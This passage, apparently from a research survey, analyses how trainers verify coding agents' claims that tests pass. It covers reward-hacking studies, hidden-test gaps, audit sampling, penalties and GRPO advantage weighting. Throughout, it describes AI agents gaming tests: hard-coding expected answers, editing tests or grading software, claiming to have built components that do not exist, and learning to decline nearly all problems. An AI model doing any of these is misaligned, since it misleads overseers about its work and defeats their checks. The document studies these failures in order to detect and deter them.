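A better experiment is to change what the agent is told about the check without training it further. If it starts protecting different tests as soon as it is told those will count, it is using information about the check. If it keeps breaking the same tests, habit is the more likely explanation. The agent's commands can also help distinguish the two, for example if it searches for the list of selected tests.

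Some agents trust the tests they have. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, two agents solved more tasks overall when given a small set of regression tests, but one failed 8 tasks that it had solved without the tests, and the other failed 17. In some of these cases, the agent saw all the tests pass and stopped work before it found the right fix. No training was involved, and the agents did not appear to be trying to game the tests.

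### Gaps between the claim and the check

A patch can pass a partial rerun even though other tests fail, which makes the agent's claim that "all tests pass" false. A patch can also make that claim true without doing the task. The table groups these cases by the gap between what the agent claims and what the trainer checks.

| Gap | Example | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Tests never selected | A patch breaks a test outside the fixed subset | Fixed subsets, and selectors that always give some tests a low score |
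| Unrecorded dependencies | A patch affects a test through a link missing from the record | Safe selection and test impact analysis |
| Code fitted to the checked tests | A program is right for the tested inputs and wrong for others | Any check whose tests the agent can see or predict |
| Changed tests or selector inputs | A patch weakens a test, or changes a file that the selector relies on | Any check that trusts files from the agent's sandbox |
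| Reports broader than the check | 100 tests pass and the agent reports that the whole feature works | Any check |

A full rerun closes the gaps left by unselected tests and unrecorded dependencies. Code can still pass a full rerun if it was fitted to the tests or if the tests were weakened, and a report can cover things that no test examines. All of these gaps can also arise by accident. For example, an agent may update an outdated test in good faith and leave it too weak to catch a real error.

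### What hidden tests reveal

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much worse agents' programs do on tests that the agents can't see. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which check one feature at a time. An average of 93 hidden tests check the same features in combination. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden tests, the gap is

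$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}} .$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden results tended to be larger for larger programs. For every tenfold increase in code size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size predicted the gap only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

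Similar gaps can have very different causes, as four of the programs show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Main reason for the hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Features work alone but don't share information |
| C compiler, final version | 97% | 0% | It stores the answers to the visible tests |
| C compiler, earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | It is a real compiler but incomplete |
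| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepts invalid programs |

The two versions of the C compiler came from a search that generated many candidate programs and kept the one with the best visible score. The search discarded a working but incomplete compiler in favor of one that compiled nothing. The model's weights never changed, so selecting by visible score was enough to produce this result.

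In a separate project, Claude Opus 4.6 built Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 C programs. All the programs were valid, so the suite never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. The compiler still passed more than 97% of the hidden tests on valid programs that combined several features. A fixed subset that leaves out a whole category of tests could create a similar blind spot.

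Reward hacking explains only part of the gap, though Zhao and colleagues use the term for all of it. When they inspected programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. The hidden tests are also harder than the visible ones, so an unfinished program would show a gap even if the agent hadn't tried to game the tests.

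Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. Adding tests of combined features cut the SQL database's gap from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. The extra tests helped most when the agent could do the work but had lacked feedback.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used a hidden set much closer to a random sample. They gave agents 154 hard programming competition problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. For each problem they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The main comparison covered three commercial agents that used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models.

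Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. By manual review, seven were reward hacking, such as storing the expected answers. Three used a rule of thumb that worked for many of the tests but didn't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. A trainer that treated all fourteen as gaming would have been wrong about those four.

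The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. On problems with sound tests, three of Claude's rule-of-thumb solutions passed both the visible and hidden tests. Random hidden tests share the weaknesses of the suite they come from, so a program that exploits those weaknesses can pass the hidden tests too. The claim "all tests pass" was true for these three programs, so they would have passed a full rerun. A GPT-5 judge that read the code had no known misses and one false alarm on those problems, but Gabor and colleagues note that others have had less success with such judges, especially on larger codebases.

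Hidden tests can be wrong as well. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built from real repositories, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to check the patch for stored answers or an edited test, which are much stronger evidence of gaming than the failure itself.

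### How gaming grows and spreads during training

The agents in those benchmarks weren't being trained. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied training itself in *Countdown-Code*, using a number puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its answer file and the test file. The reward depends on whether that test passes. A separate check, which doesn't affect the reward, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

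The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to game the test, and the other six improved at the puzzle. They then gave those six about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the test, including about 1.2% that passed only because o4-mini had cheated. With these examples, models that had resisted gaming began to do it within 100 training steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a gaming rate of more than 96%. A Llama model of similar size still didn't learn to game the test, so the effect depends on the model.

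Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating close to zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Training another model on every solution that passes a partial rerun could similarly teach it the failures that the rerun missed, though the puzzles involved obvious tampering rather than missed regressions.

Gaming also spread to tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and showed them up to three tests per problem while hiding the rest. They counted a solution as gaming only if another model judged that it copied test values or returned a fixed answer to pass. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On harder problems from the LeetCode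 website, the trained models' rates were 10% to 14%.

Models that had learned to alter the test in the puzzle often switched to hard-coding the expected answers on HumanEval. This suggests that they had learned a general tendency to satisfy the visible check, rather than a single method of doing so. If so, closing one gap might lead an agent to look for another.

Khalifa and colleagues don't count every hidden failure as gaming. In one case, a program was supposed to add up periods of time without counting overlaps twice. It handled overlaps wrongly but passed because the visible examples had none. They classified this as an ordinary bug, since nothing in the code depended on the particular test values.

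In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) come closest to testing how a model responds to a known fixed subset of tests. In one of their training environments, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program earns full reward if it passes those, even if it fails the others. They trained two Qwen models on 950 LeetCode problems, with ten runs per model. Among programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong code was fairly common and programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but stored answers still came to dominate training.

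This is likely because stored answers pass the examples almost every time, while a faulty general solution passes only when its errors don't affect the examples. Quick fixes have the same advantage in the example above. However, the prompt's request for minimal code that passes the examples partly encouraged this behavior.

In another of their environments, the model could replace the tests with its own. With more rollouts per problem, gaming tended to take over sooner, probably because a rare shortcut was more likely to appear and earn a reward. Compared with standard orderings of the problems, orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the point at which half of all rollouts were gaming by an average of 96.6%.

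Data from a larger training system suggest that shortcuts don't always benefit an agent. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team reviewed a coding agent's rollouts on real repository tasks after removing later code changes from the repositories' histories and disabling network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
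| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing the grading software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Rollouts that changed the tests or grading software passed less often than average, so these changes may have helped little in the protected environment. Agents may also make them mainly on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if the changes sometimes worked. Retrieving a solution was still associated with success.

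The team then penalized suspicious searches for information during training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that involved flagged behavior fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, and unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitoring system was used to penalize the searches and to measure the results, so passes that used any shortcut it didn't recognize would be counted as unflagged.

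### When the report goes beyond the tests

The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how a report can be wrong even when nearly all the tests pass. They told agents to deliver a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call, and graded it with 222 tests of a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In eleven runs where agents used the tests, their work passed 221 or 222.

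In seven of those eleven runs, the demonstration page did some of the work itself and the corresponding library code was unused or missing. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library and reran the tests. In one run, disabling the code for resizing columns didn't change the result of any of the 29 resizing tests. In another, where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of them fail.

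One agent reported "222 passed" and listed the components of a library it said it had built. Later grading gave 221 passes, so the count was nearly right, but there was no library, and all the code was in a single file of 1,758 lines. A trainer can't catch this by running more of the same tests and has to check the claim about the library separately.

It is less clear how often training makes reports less truthful. In a small early trial, *CoHARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a reward that combined tests with a model's judgment. False claims that the task was complete rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) searched the first 40 turns of training rollouts for claims of success by agents that hadn't run any program. It found them in only 0.4% to 0.6% of rollouts, whether rewards were based on tests or on written criteria. The search would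 miss an agent that ran a few of the tests and then claimed that every test had passed.

### The missing experiment

These experiments show that models can learn to exploit visible or editable tests. None of them trained an agent on real repositories with a partial rerun and measured whether it came to break more of the tests that the trainer skipped, so we can't tell from them whether an agent would adapt to a hidden subset, a dependency record or a trained selector, or how quickly.

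A direct experiment would randomly split each task's regression tests into two halves and base the reward on only one half. Occasional full reruns that don't affect the reward would show how often patches break tests in each half. Because the split is random, the two rates should be about equal at first. If they moved apart during training, the agent would have adapted to the choice of tests. The experimenter could then tell the agent that the other half now counts. If the agent immediately changed which tests it broke, that would suggest deliberate reasoning, while no change would suggest habit.

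Training a second group of agents with a new random sample of tests for each rollout would show how much unpredictability helps. Without such results, the case for several of the countermeasures below rests on arithmetic and evidence from related settings.

### Drawing the sample after submission

An agent can't fit its code to a random sample that doesn't exist yet. The trainer can ensure this with a procedure called commit-then-sample:

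1. The agent submits its patch and its report.
2. The trainer stores copies that the agent can no longer change.
3. The trainer draws the tests at random, using a random number generator that the agent can't read or influence.
4. The trainer runs those tests on the stored patch.

If the agent knew in advance which 100 of the 2,000 tests the trainer would rerun, it could make sure that those passed and ignore the rest. If the trainer instead draws the tests at random after the agent submits its work, any test might be rerun, so the usual catch rates for random samples apply. Waiting until after submission doesn't help if the agent can predict the choice, for example because the trainer always reruns the same subset.

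There is some evidence that agents test more broadly when they can't see the grader. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which default values had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model handled and tested only unnamed functions. After training with a hidden grader, the model started from the named example in the specification, then tried many variants. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that an agent does better to test everything it was asked for when any part might be graded.

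An unpredictable check can still be too weak to stop drift. In the example with quick and careful fixes, a random sample of 100 tests catches the broken test only 5% of the time. This lowers the average reward for a quick fix from 0.8 to 0.76, still above the 0.6 for a careful fix. The trainer would have to run more than 500 tests before careful fixes earned more. If the quick fix broke 20 tests, a sample of 100 would be enough, because the average reward for a quick fix would fall to about 0.29.

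### Giving every test a chance

A trainer misses regressions in unselected tests and effects through unrecorded dependencies because some tests have no chance of running. Adding a random sample of the tests that the selector skipped can at least partly close both gaps. Slow tests and any that the trainer usually leaves out for convenience must also be eligible for the sample, since otherwise an agent can break them without penalty.

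The random part also limits the agent's influence over the selection. If a selector chooses tests based on the edited files, the agent can change which tests run by editing different files. The random sample doesn't depend on the patch, so it covers tests that the agent's choice of files would have excluded.

However, a positive chance can be very small. In the earlier example of a selector with a random sample added, each skipped test had a 6.25% chance of running. A quick fix that breaks one of them still earns an average reward of 0.75. The sample will eventually reveal the problem, but it won't make careful fixes more rewarding than quick ones unless the trainer samples more tests or penalizes a caught failure beyond withholding the reward.

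### Restoring the tests and using a clean sandbox

Restoring the official test files before grading removes the reward for weakening them. The trainer should also use its own copy of the dependency record and the selector's settings, and compute the list of files the patch changed itself, because an agent could otherwise change which tests run without editing any tests.

Restoring only the test files can still leave an agent ways to game the check. In the puzzle experiment, one model changed the target number, which was in the same file as its answer, so the original test would still have passed. A trainer has to protect everything that defines the task, including input data and configuration, and update in advance any existing tests that the task will make invalid.

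A clean sandbox removes leftover processes, altered software and stored results from the agent's session. It also keeps hidden tests away from the agent. In an early run of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the graders added the hidden tests for each request to the agent's working copy, where they stayed during later requests. This raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, partly by revealing names and conventions that later tests relied on. In the main experiment, the graders saved the agent's code before adding any hidden tests and graded a throwaway copy.

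Even in a clean sandbox, the agent's code may run in the same process as the test framework and interfere with it. Hu and colleagues therefore built a second grader that runs the program in a separate process and compares its answers outside the usual framework. During training, pass rates under the usual framework rose above those under the isolated grader, mostly because of interference that the isolated grader blocked. They used the isolated grader only to measure the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have developed if that grader had supplied the reward.

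A separate sandbox can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains a model to write tests, runs each submission in an independent sandbox and leaves the whole attempt out of the update if an operational error occurs. Counting such errors as test failures would penalize good patches, and counting them as passes would give the agent a reason to cause them.

### Asking for a result for each test

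Before drawing the sample, the trainer can require the agent to report whether each test passed, failed or was not run. The agent then makes 2,000 separate statements instead of the single claim that all tests pass, and a rerun can confirm or refute each one it covers. The trainer can also distinguish a faulty patch from a false report, because a drawn test may fail just as the agent said it would.

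The trainer can use the agent's answers to decide what to check. If the agent reports that it ran 300 tests and skipped 1,700, the trainer can check the 300 against the command log and rerun mostly tests from the other 1,700. It should still give every test some chance of being rerun, or the agent could learn to mark risky tests as passed.

An agent can easily guess a detailed report, though. If one of the 2,000 tests fails, an agent that marks them all as passed without running any is correct on 99.95% of them, and rerunning a random sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of exposing the false entry. Checking the command log is a better way to catch an agent that didn't run the tests.

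## How often to check and what a caught false claim should cost

A check that catches 5% of false claims can still discourage them if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Economists have long studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay, assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere.

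### The deterrence inequality

Suppose an agent has a patch that fails at least one test. If it honestly reports the failure, it earns a reward of $h$. If it claims "all tests pass", it earns 1 when the trainer misses the false claim and $-L$ when the trainer catches it. With a probability $p$ of being caught, the false claim earns on average

$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-L) = 1 - p(1+L) .$$

Honesty pays more when $h$ exceeds this amount, which means

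$$p > \frac{1-h}{1+L} .$$

Under the usual binary reward, $h$ and $L$ are both zero, so $p$ would have to exceed 1. Even catching every false claim would only make the two reports equally rewarding. The table gives the catch rate the trainer has to exceed in other cases.

| Penalty $L$ | $h = 0$ | $h = 0.2$ | $h = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 10% |
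| 19 | 5% | 4% | 2.5% |

The catch rate depends on how many claims the trainer checks and how likely each check is to find a failure. In the running example, rerunning the full test suite for 5% of claims takes as many test runs as rerunning a random sample of 100 tests for every claim. If the patch breaks one test, either method catches the false claim 5% of the time, so with $h = 0$ the penalty has to exceed 19. If the patch breaks 20 tests, sampling catches the false claim 64% of the time and a penalty of about 0.6 is enough, while full reruns still catch it only 5% of the time.

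The necessary penalty also depends on what else the agent could do. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between quick fixes, which repair the bug 80% of the time but break a regression test, and careful fixes, which earn 0.6 on average. If the agent claims success whenever it repairs the bug and earns nothing otherwise, a quick fix checked with 100-test samples earns an average of $0.8 \times (0.95 - 0.05L)$. This falls below 0.6 once the penalty $L$ exceeds 4. The penalty needed to make careful fixes more rewarding can therefore be much smaller than the one needed to make an agent admit a failure.

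### Paying for honest failure reports

Rewarding honest reports of failure lets the trainer check less or punish less. Raising $h$ from 0 to 0.5 halves the required catch rate. At a catch rate of 5%, it lowers the required penalty from 19 to 9.

In theory, this doesn't discourage work, because an agent that tries and fails can still report the failure and collect $h$. In practice, training may teach the agent to give up. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining to answer. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of validation problems and solved 1.5%. It also declined every one of 400 LiveCodeBench problems, including 142 rated easy.

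Under those rewards, declining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 10%, so the model probably declined some problems it could have solved. GRPO's scaling may have contributed. In a group with seven wrong programs and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct program would get in its place, even though the refusal's reward is a tenth as large.

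In another run, Agarwal and colleagues kept the reward of 0.1 for declining but added a second model that looked for bugs. A wrong program got a reward of −1 if the second model caught it and 0.1 if not. Wrong programs still made up about 60% of all samples at the end, close to the starting share. One likely reason for the contrast is that an uncaught wrong program now got the same reward as declining, though the runs also differed in other ways.

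To avoid rewarding agents for giving up, a trainer could give the reward $h$ only if the patch passes the fail-to-pass tests and the agent correctly names the regression tests the patch broke. An empty patch would earn nothing. An agent would also get no reward for admitting that the bug remains, but the trainer would catch a false claim about the fail-to-pass tests because it runs them every time.

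### What audit theory adds

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes a similar problem for organizations, such as benefits agencies, that pay people according to what they report and can verify only some of the reports. It builds on Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification (contracts where checking a report costs money) and on Mookherjee and Png's 1989 paper on auditing. This older research shows when it is best to audit at random, with a probability that depends on the report.

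In the model of Das and colleagues, a person who makes report $k$ receives $\text{pay}(k)$ and loses $\text{pen}(k)$ if an audit shows that the report is false. Someone whose true report would be $i$ has no reason to report $k$ instead if

$$p_k > \frac{\text{pay}(k) - \text{pay}(i)}{\text{pen}(k)} ,$$

where $p_k$ is the audit probability for that report. With payments of 1 and $h$ and a penalty of $1+L$, this is the inequality above.

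The report with the lowest reward needs no audits because an agent gains nothing by making it falsely. A trainer can therefore concentrate audits on claims of success. If all such claims earn the same reward and risk the same penalty, a trainer with a limited audit budget minimizes the largest gain from lying by auditing them all at the same rate.

Claims that earn a higher reward need to be audited more often. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for reporting "all tests pass", 0.5 for "the bug is fixed but some regression tests fail", and 0 for "the bug is not fixed". An agent caught in a false claim gets −1 instead of the reward. To deter false claims from an agent that hasn't fixed the bug, the trainer has to audit more than half of the first kind of claim and more than a third of the second.

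Auditing slightly too little can waste the whole effort. In one example from the paper, everyone who can gain by lying does so if the audit probability is below 25%, and everyone is honest above that. The organization's payoff, after the cost of audits, is 0.24 at an audit probability of 24% and 1.87 at 26%. Raising the probability further only adds costs.

Das and colleagues also find that adjusting audit rates to the mix of reports doesn't improve on the best fixed rates if penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments and no single person can affect the mix. The organization has to know how many people have each true type to set the best rates. Das and colleagues offer a learning method for when these numbers are unknown and change over time, as they would with an agent in training, but it assumes that everyone responds optimally to each new set of rates and that audits never make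 mistakes.

Their model also assumes that the organization commits to its audit rates in advance. If the auditor instead decides case by case, and each audit lowers its own payoff, higher penalties may not reduce lying, a result known as the paradox of penalties. Suppose a false claim is worth 1 to the agent, an audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 0.1, and catching a false claim raises it by 1. In the equilibrium that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the auditor checks 20% of the time when the penalty gap between honest and caught agents is 5. Doubling the gap to 10 halves the audit rate, and agents are honest 90% of the time in both cases. A trainer can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in software. The paradox is more of a risk when the auditor is also a model in training, since it may learn to stop checking an agent that is usually honest.

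### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

With $h = 0$, the inequality depends only on the product of $p$ and $1+L$. Catch rates of 20%, 5% and 2% should therefore deter equally if the total loss from being caught is 5, 20 and 50, respectively. Auditing less often with a larger penalty would then save machine time. If all 512 rollouts in the running example claim success, full reruns at these three rates take about 34, 8.5 and 3.4 machine-hours per step.

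Becker drew the same conclusion about fines. As Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their survey, *law, public enforcement of*, a government can save enforcement costs and keep the expected fine the same by raising the fine to the maximum and lowering the chance of detection to match. They add that this may no longer be best if people dislike risk, because a rare, very large fine exposes them to more of it. Becker himself mentions a common belief among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment matters more than its severity, and says no prominent theory explains why.

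Maximum penalties can also encourage worse offenses. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper, who has less reason not to kill the victim if the punishment would be the same. Likewise, if a false test claim already carries the largest penalty, an agent that makes one faces no further penalty for tampering with the grading software. A trainer can penalize tampering more than false claims, or make tampering more likely to be caught.

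In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of audit frequency and fine size in reinforcement learning. Their experiments used reward models, which are trained to rate text, rather than test suites. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer general prompts, using a small reward model as the routine grader. An audit replaced the small model's score with the average from two larger reward models and imposed a fine in proportion to any overrating beyond a tolerance.

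In the three main settings, the audit rate multiplied by the size of the fine was 1. The researchers ran each setting three times for 600 steps. Two other models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Audits | Fine multiplier | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
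| Random 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random 5%, score replaced without a fine | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% in practice | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every response, score replaced without a fine | 0 | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. The share of preferred answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5), but nearly all the improvement came as the rate rose from 2% to 5%. Going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added just half a point, so the results are stronger evidence against very rare audits than for very frequent ones.

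More frequent audits also give the model more accurate scores, which could improve its answers even without deterrence. At a 5% audit rate, accurate scores alone raised the share by 1.4 points, and adding fines brought the increase to 4.3 points. The fines therefore seem to account for most of the effect at that rate. There was no such comparison at 20%.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training. With 2% audits, the lowest advantage was −28.7, compared with −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 without audits, so a few fined responses dominated each update. Unlike GRPO, their training method doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. Doing so would limit these extremes but also weaken large penalties.

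### Random and targeted audits

The targeted audits used a second small reward model from another model family. The trainer audited a response if the routine grader scored it much higher than the second model did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for this gap so that 5% of responses would exceed it at the start of training.

Targeted audits gave a result 2.3 points better than random audits of 5% of responses, though the confidence interval ran from −1.0 to 5.3. Targeted audits became more frequent as the model changed and the two graders disagreed more, reaching 8.2% of responses. Random audits raised the share of preferred answers by 0.28 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.26 for targeted audits. Random audits were therefore about as efficient, and their number was predictable.

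A model might also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Economists who study taxes look for bunching, an unusual number of taxpayers just below a threshold where taxes or enforcement increase. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the disagreement between graders. With targeted audits, there were 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more with random audits. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that the model learned to avoid the threshold. Any avoidance was small, since the total number of targeted audits rose.

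A coding agent might respond similarly to the rule "audit every patch that changes more than ten files" by limiting its patches to ten files. The trainer could raise the audit rate gradually with the number of files, so that the agent gains little by staying just under any particular number, and still audit some small patches. The size of the effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment is a poor guide here because their model could adjust a continuous score through small changes in its wording, while a patch either breaks a test or doesn't.

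### Learning from penalties

The deterrence inequality describes an agent that knows the payoffs and chooses the better option, but a policy (the model being trained) doesn't have to calculate anything. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that training "incentivizes" a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

A penalty can change a policy only through the rollouts that receive it. Suppose an agent makes ten false claims per training step. With a catch rate of 2%, the trainer catches none of them in 82% of steps, compared with 11% of steps at a catch rate of 20%. Steps with no catches can only reinforce false claims. The expected penalty can be the same in both cases if the rarer penalty is ten times larger, but the lower catch rate still leaves long periods in which the agent learns to make false claims.

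The change at the threshold is also less sudden than in the model of Das and colleagues. If honesty earns only slightly more reward than lying, training reinforces it only slightly more, and other influences on the policy could easily outweigh the difference. A trainer should therefore exceed the required catch rate by a clear margin. The agent also has to report some failures honestly during training, or training will have no such reports to reinforce.

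### When the penalty falls on an honest agent

Flaky tests can make a true claim look false. If this happens with probability $q$, a true claim earns an average of $1 - q(1+L)$. In the example, a single full rerun has an 18% false-alarm rate, so the average is about 0.1 when $L$ is 4 and −2.6 when $L$ is 19. At the higher penalty, an agent whose patch works would earn more by reporting that the patch failed.

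The average difference in reward between a true and a false claim is

$$(p-q)(1+L) .$$

The first factor is the $J$ that Rad and colleagues use to measure a check's accuracy. A higher penalty increases the difference but can't change its sign, so if a check rejects correct patches more often than faulty ones, raising the penalty makes matters worse. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about courts, where wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both weaken deterrence. Wrongful convictions also discourage people from lawful activities that could lead to a mistaken charge, much as false alarms could discourage an agent from trying tasks with flaky tests.

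Repeating failed tests once before imposing a penalty mostly solves this problem. In the example, the average penalty for a true claim is then only 0.0004, even when each penalty imposed is 19.

For false alarms that persist through repeats, the trainer can base the penalty on fault, a legal idea that Polinsky and Shavell contrast with liability for any harm caused. If the command log shows that the agent ran the full suite on its final code and saw every test pass, the trainer can withhold the reward without adding a penalty. It can reserve the penalty for agents that hid a failure they saw, or that claimed every test had passed without running them all. This requires the command log as well as the rerun, and the trainer has to record the log where the agent can't edit it.

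## Spending a limited budget of full reruns during training

A trainer can run a quick check on every rollout and audit only some of the rollouts that pass. In the running example, the quick check could rerun 100 randomly chosen tests in one minute, and an audit would rerun the other 1,900 in 19 minutes. If 400 of the 512 rollouts pass and the trainer audits 28% of those, testing takes 2,640 minutes per step, about a quarter of the time full reruns would take.

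Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to spend such a budget in training with GRPO. They distinguish selection, which decides which passing rollouts to audit, from correction, which decides what reward to give an accepted failure that the audit catches. The deterrence inequality deals with correction for one rollout at a time, but under GRPO the same penalty can have a strong effect in one group and none in another.

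The reward is $a$ for a rollout that passes the partial check, $b$ for one that fails it, and $c$ for one that passes it but is caught failing by a full rerun. With the usual binary reward, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. A group has $K$ rollouts, of which $k$ pass the partial check.

### Weighting the failures that audits catch

Suppose the trainer audits each passing rollout with probability $p$. Accepted failures that escape the audit keep the reward $a$, so if the trainer simply gives $c$ to the ones it catches, their average reward stays too high. Inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952 for sample surveys, makes up for this by enlarging the correction. A caught failure receives

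$$a + \frac{c-a}{p} ,$$

and the average reward of an accepted failure is then

$$(1-p)\,a + p\left(a + \frac{c-a}{p}\right) = c .$$

With a binary reward, $c = 0$ and an audit rate of 25%, a caught failure gets a reward of −3. For every failure caught, an average of three aren't audited and get a reward of 1, so the average reward for a failure is zero, the same as if the trainer had audited everything.

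Some trainers use centered advantages, which are the reward minus the group's mean. Subtracting a mean preserves averages, so if every reward is correct on average, every centered advantage is too. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on which failures the audit happened to catch, so its advantages can be wrong on average even when the rewards are correct on average.

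Li and colleagues give an example from Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which a model can rig its own test. There $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 0.2. Four of eight rollouts are accepted failures and the other four fail the cheap check. To measure how strongly training favors the accepted failures, they add up the advantages of these rollouts, the set $H$, and divide by the group size. They call the result the hack mass:

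$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in H} A_i .$$

Without audits, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.535. This standard deviation uses a divisor of $K-1$, so the advantages are slightly smaller than those given by the earlier formula. Each accepted failure has an advantage of 0.5 / 0.535 = 0.935, and the hack mass is +0.468. If the trainer audits all four passes and gives each caught failure a reward of −0.8, the hack mass falls to −0.468.

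With an audit rate of 28%, inverse-probability weighting gives a caught failure a reward of −5.94. The table shows the outcome for each number of failures caught.

| Failures caught | Chance | Hack mass, centered | Hack mass, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.250 | +0.468 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.196 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.643 | −0.212 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −1.089 | −0.330 |
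| 4 | 0.6% | −1.536 | −0.468 |
| **Average** | | **−0.250** | **+0.016** |
| **Full audit** | | **−0.250** | **−0.468** |

In the centered column, each catch lowers the hack mass by the same amount, so the rare large corrections exactly balance the frequent escapes. After division by the standard deviation, the second catch lowers it much less than the first. One very low reward inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks every advantage in the group, and no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47 however low the reward is. The three failures that escape also score well relative to the one caught, each getting an advantage of +0.59, compared with +0.17 for a rollout that failed the cheap check.

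The full audit needs more than three times as many audits, so this comparison doesn't hold the number of audits equal. If the trainer audited this whole group 28% of the time and gave −0.8 to each caught failure, the average hack mass would be +0.206, which is worse than +0.016.

The same difference between the two kinds of advantage appeared in training on the puzzle. In single runs with inverse-probability weighting, accepted failures fell from about a quarter of rollouts to 0.82% with centered advantages, but only to 19.06% when advantages were divided by the standard deviation.

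### A penalty that reverses the push

The obvious reward for a caught failure is $b$, the same as for any other failure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* counts confirmed hacks as failures and gives them a reward of zero. It also trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures, so a group drops out of training if every pass in it is a confirmed hack.

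In the group of eight, setting $c = b$ gives every rollout a reward of 0.2 and an advantage of zero. The audit therefore stops training from reinforcing the accepted failures in this group, but it doesn't discourage them. Accepted failures in unaudited groups still earn positive advantages.

Li and colleagues propose the reflected penalty,

$$c = 2b - a ,$$

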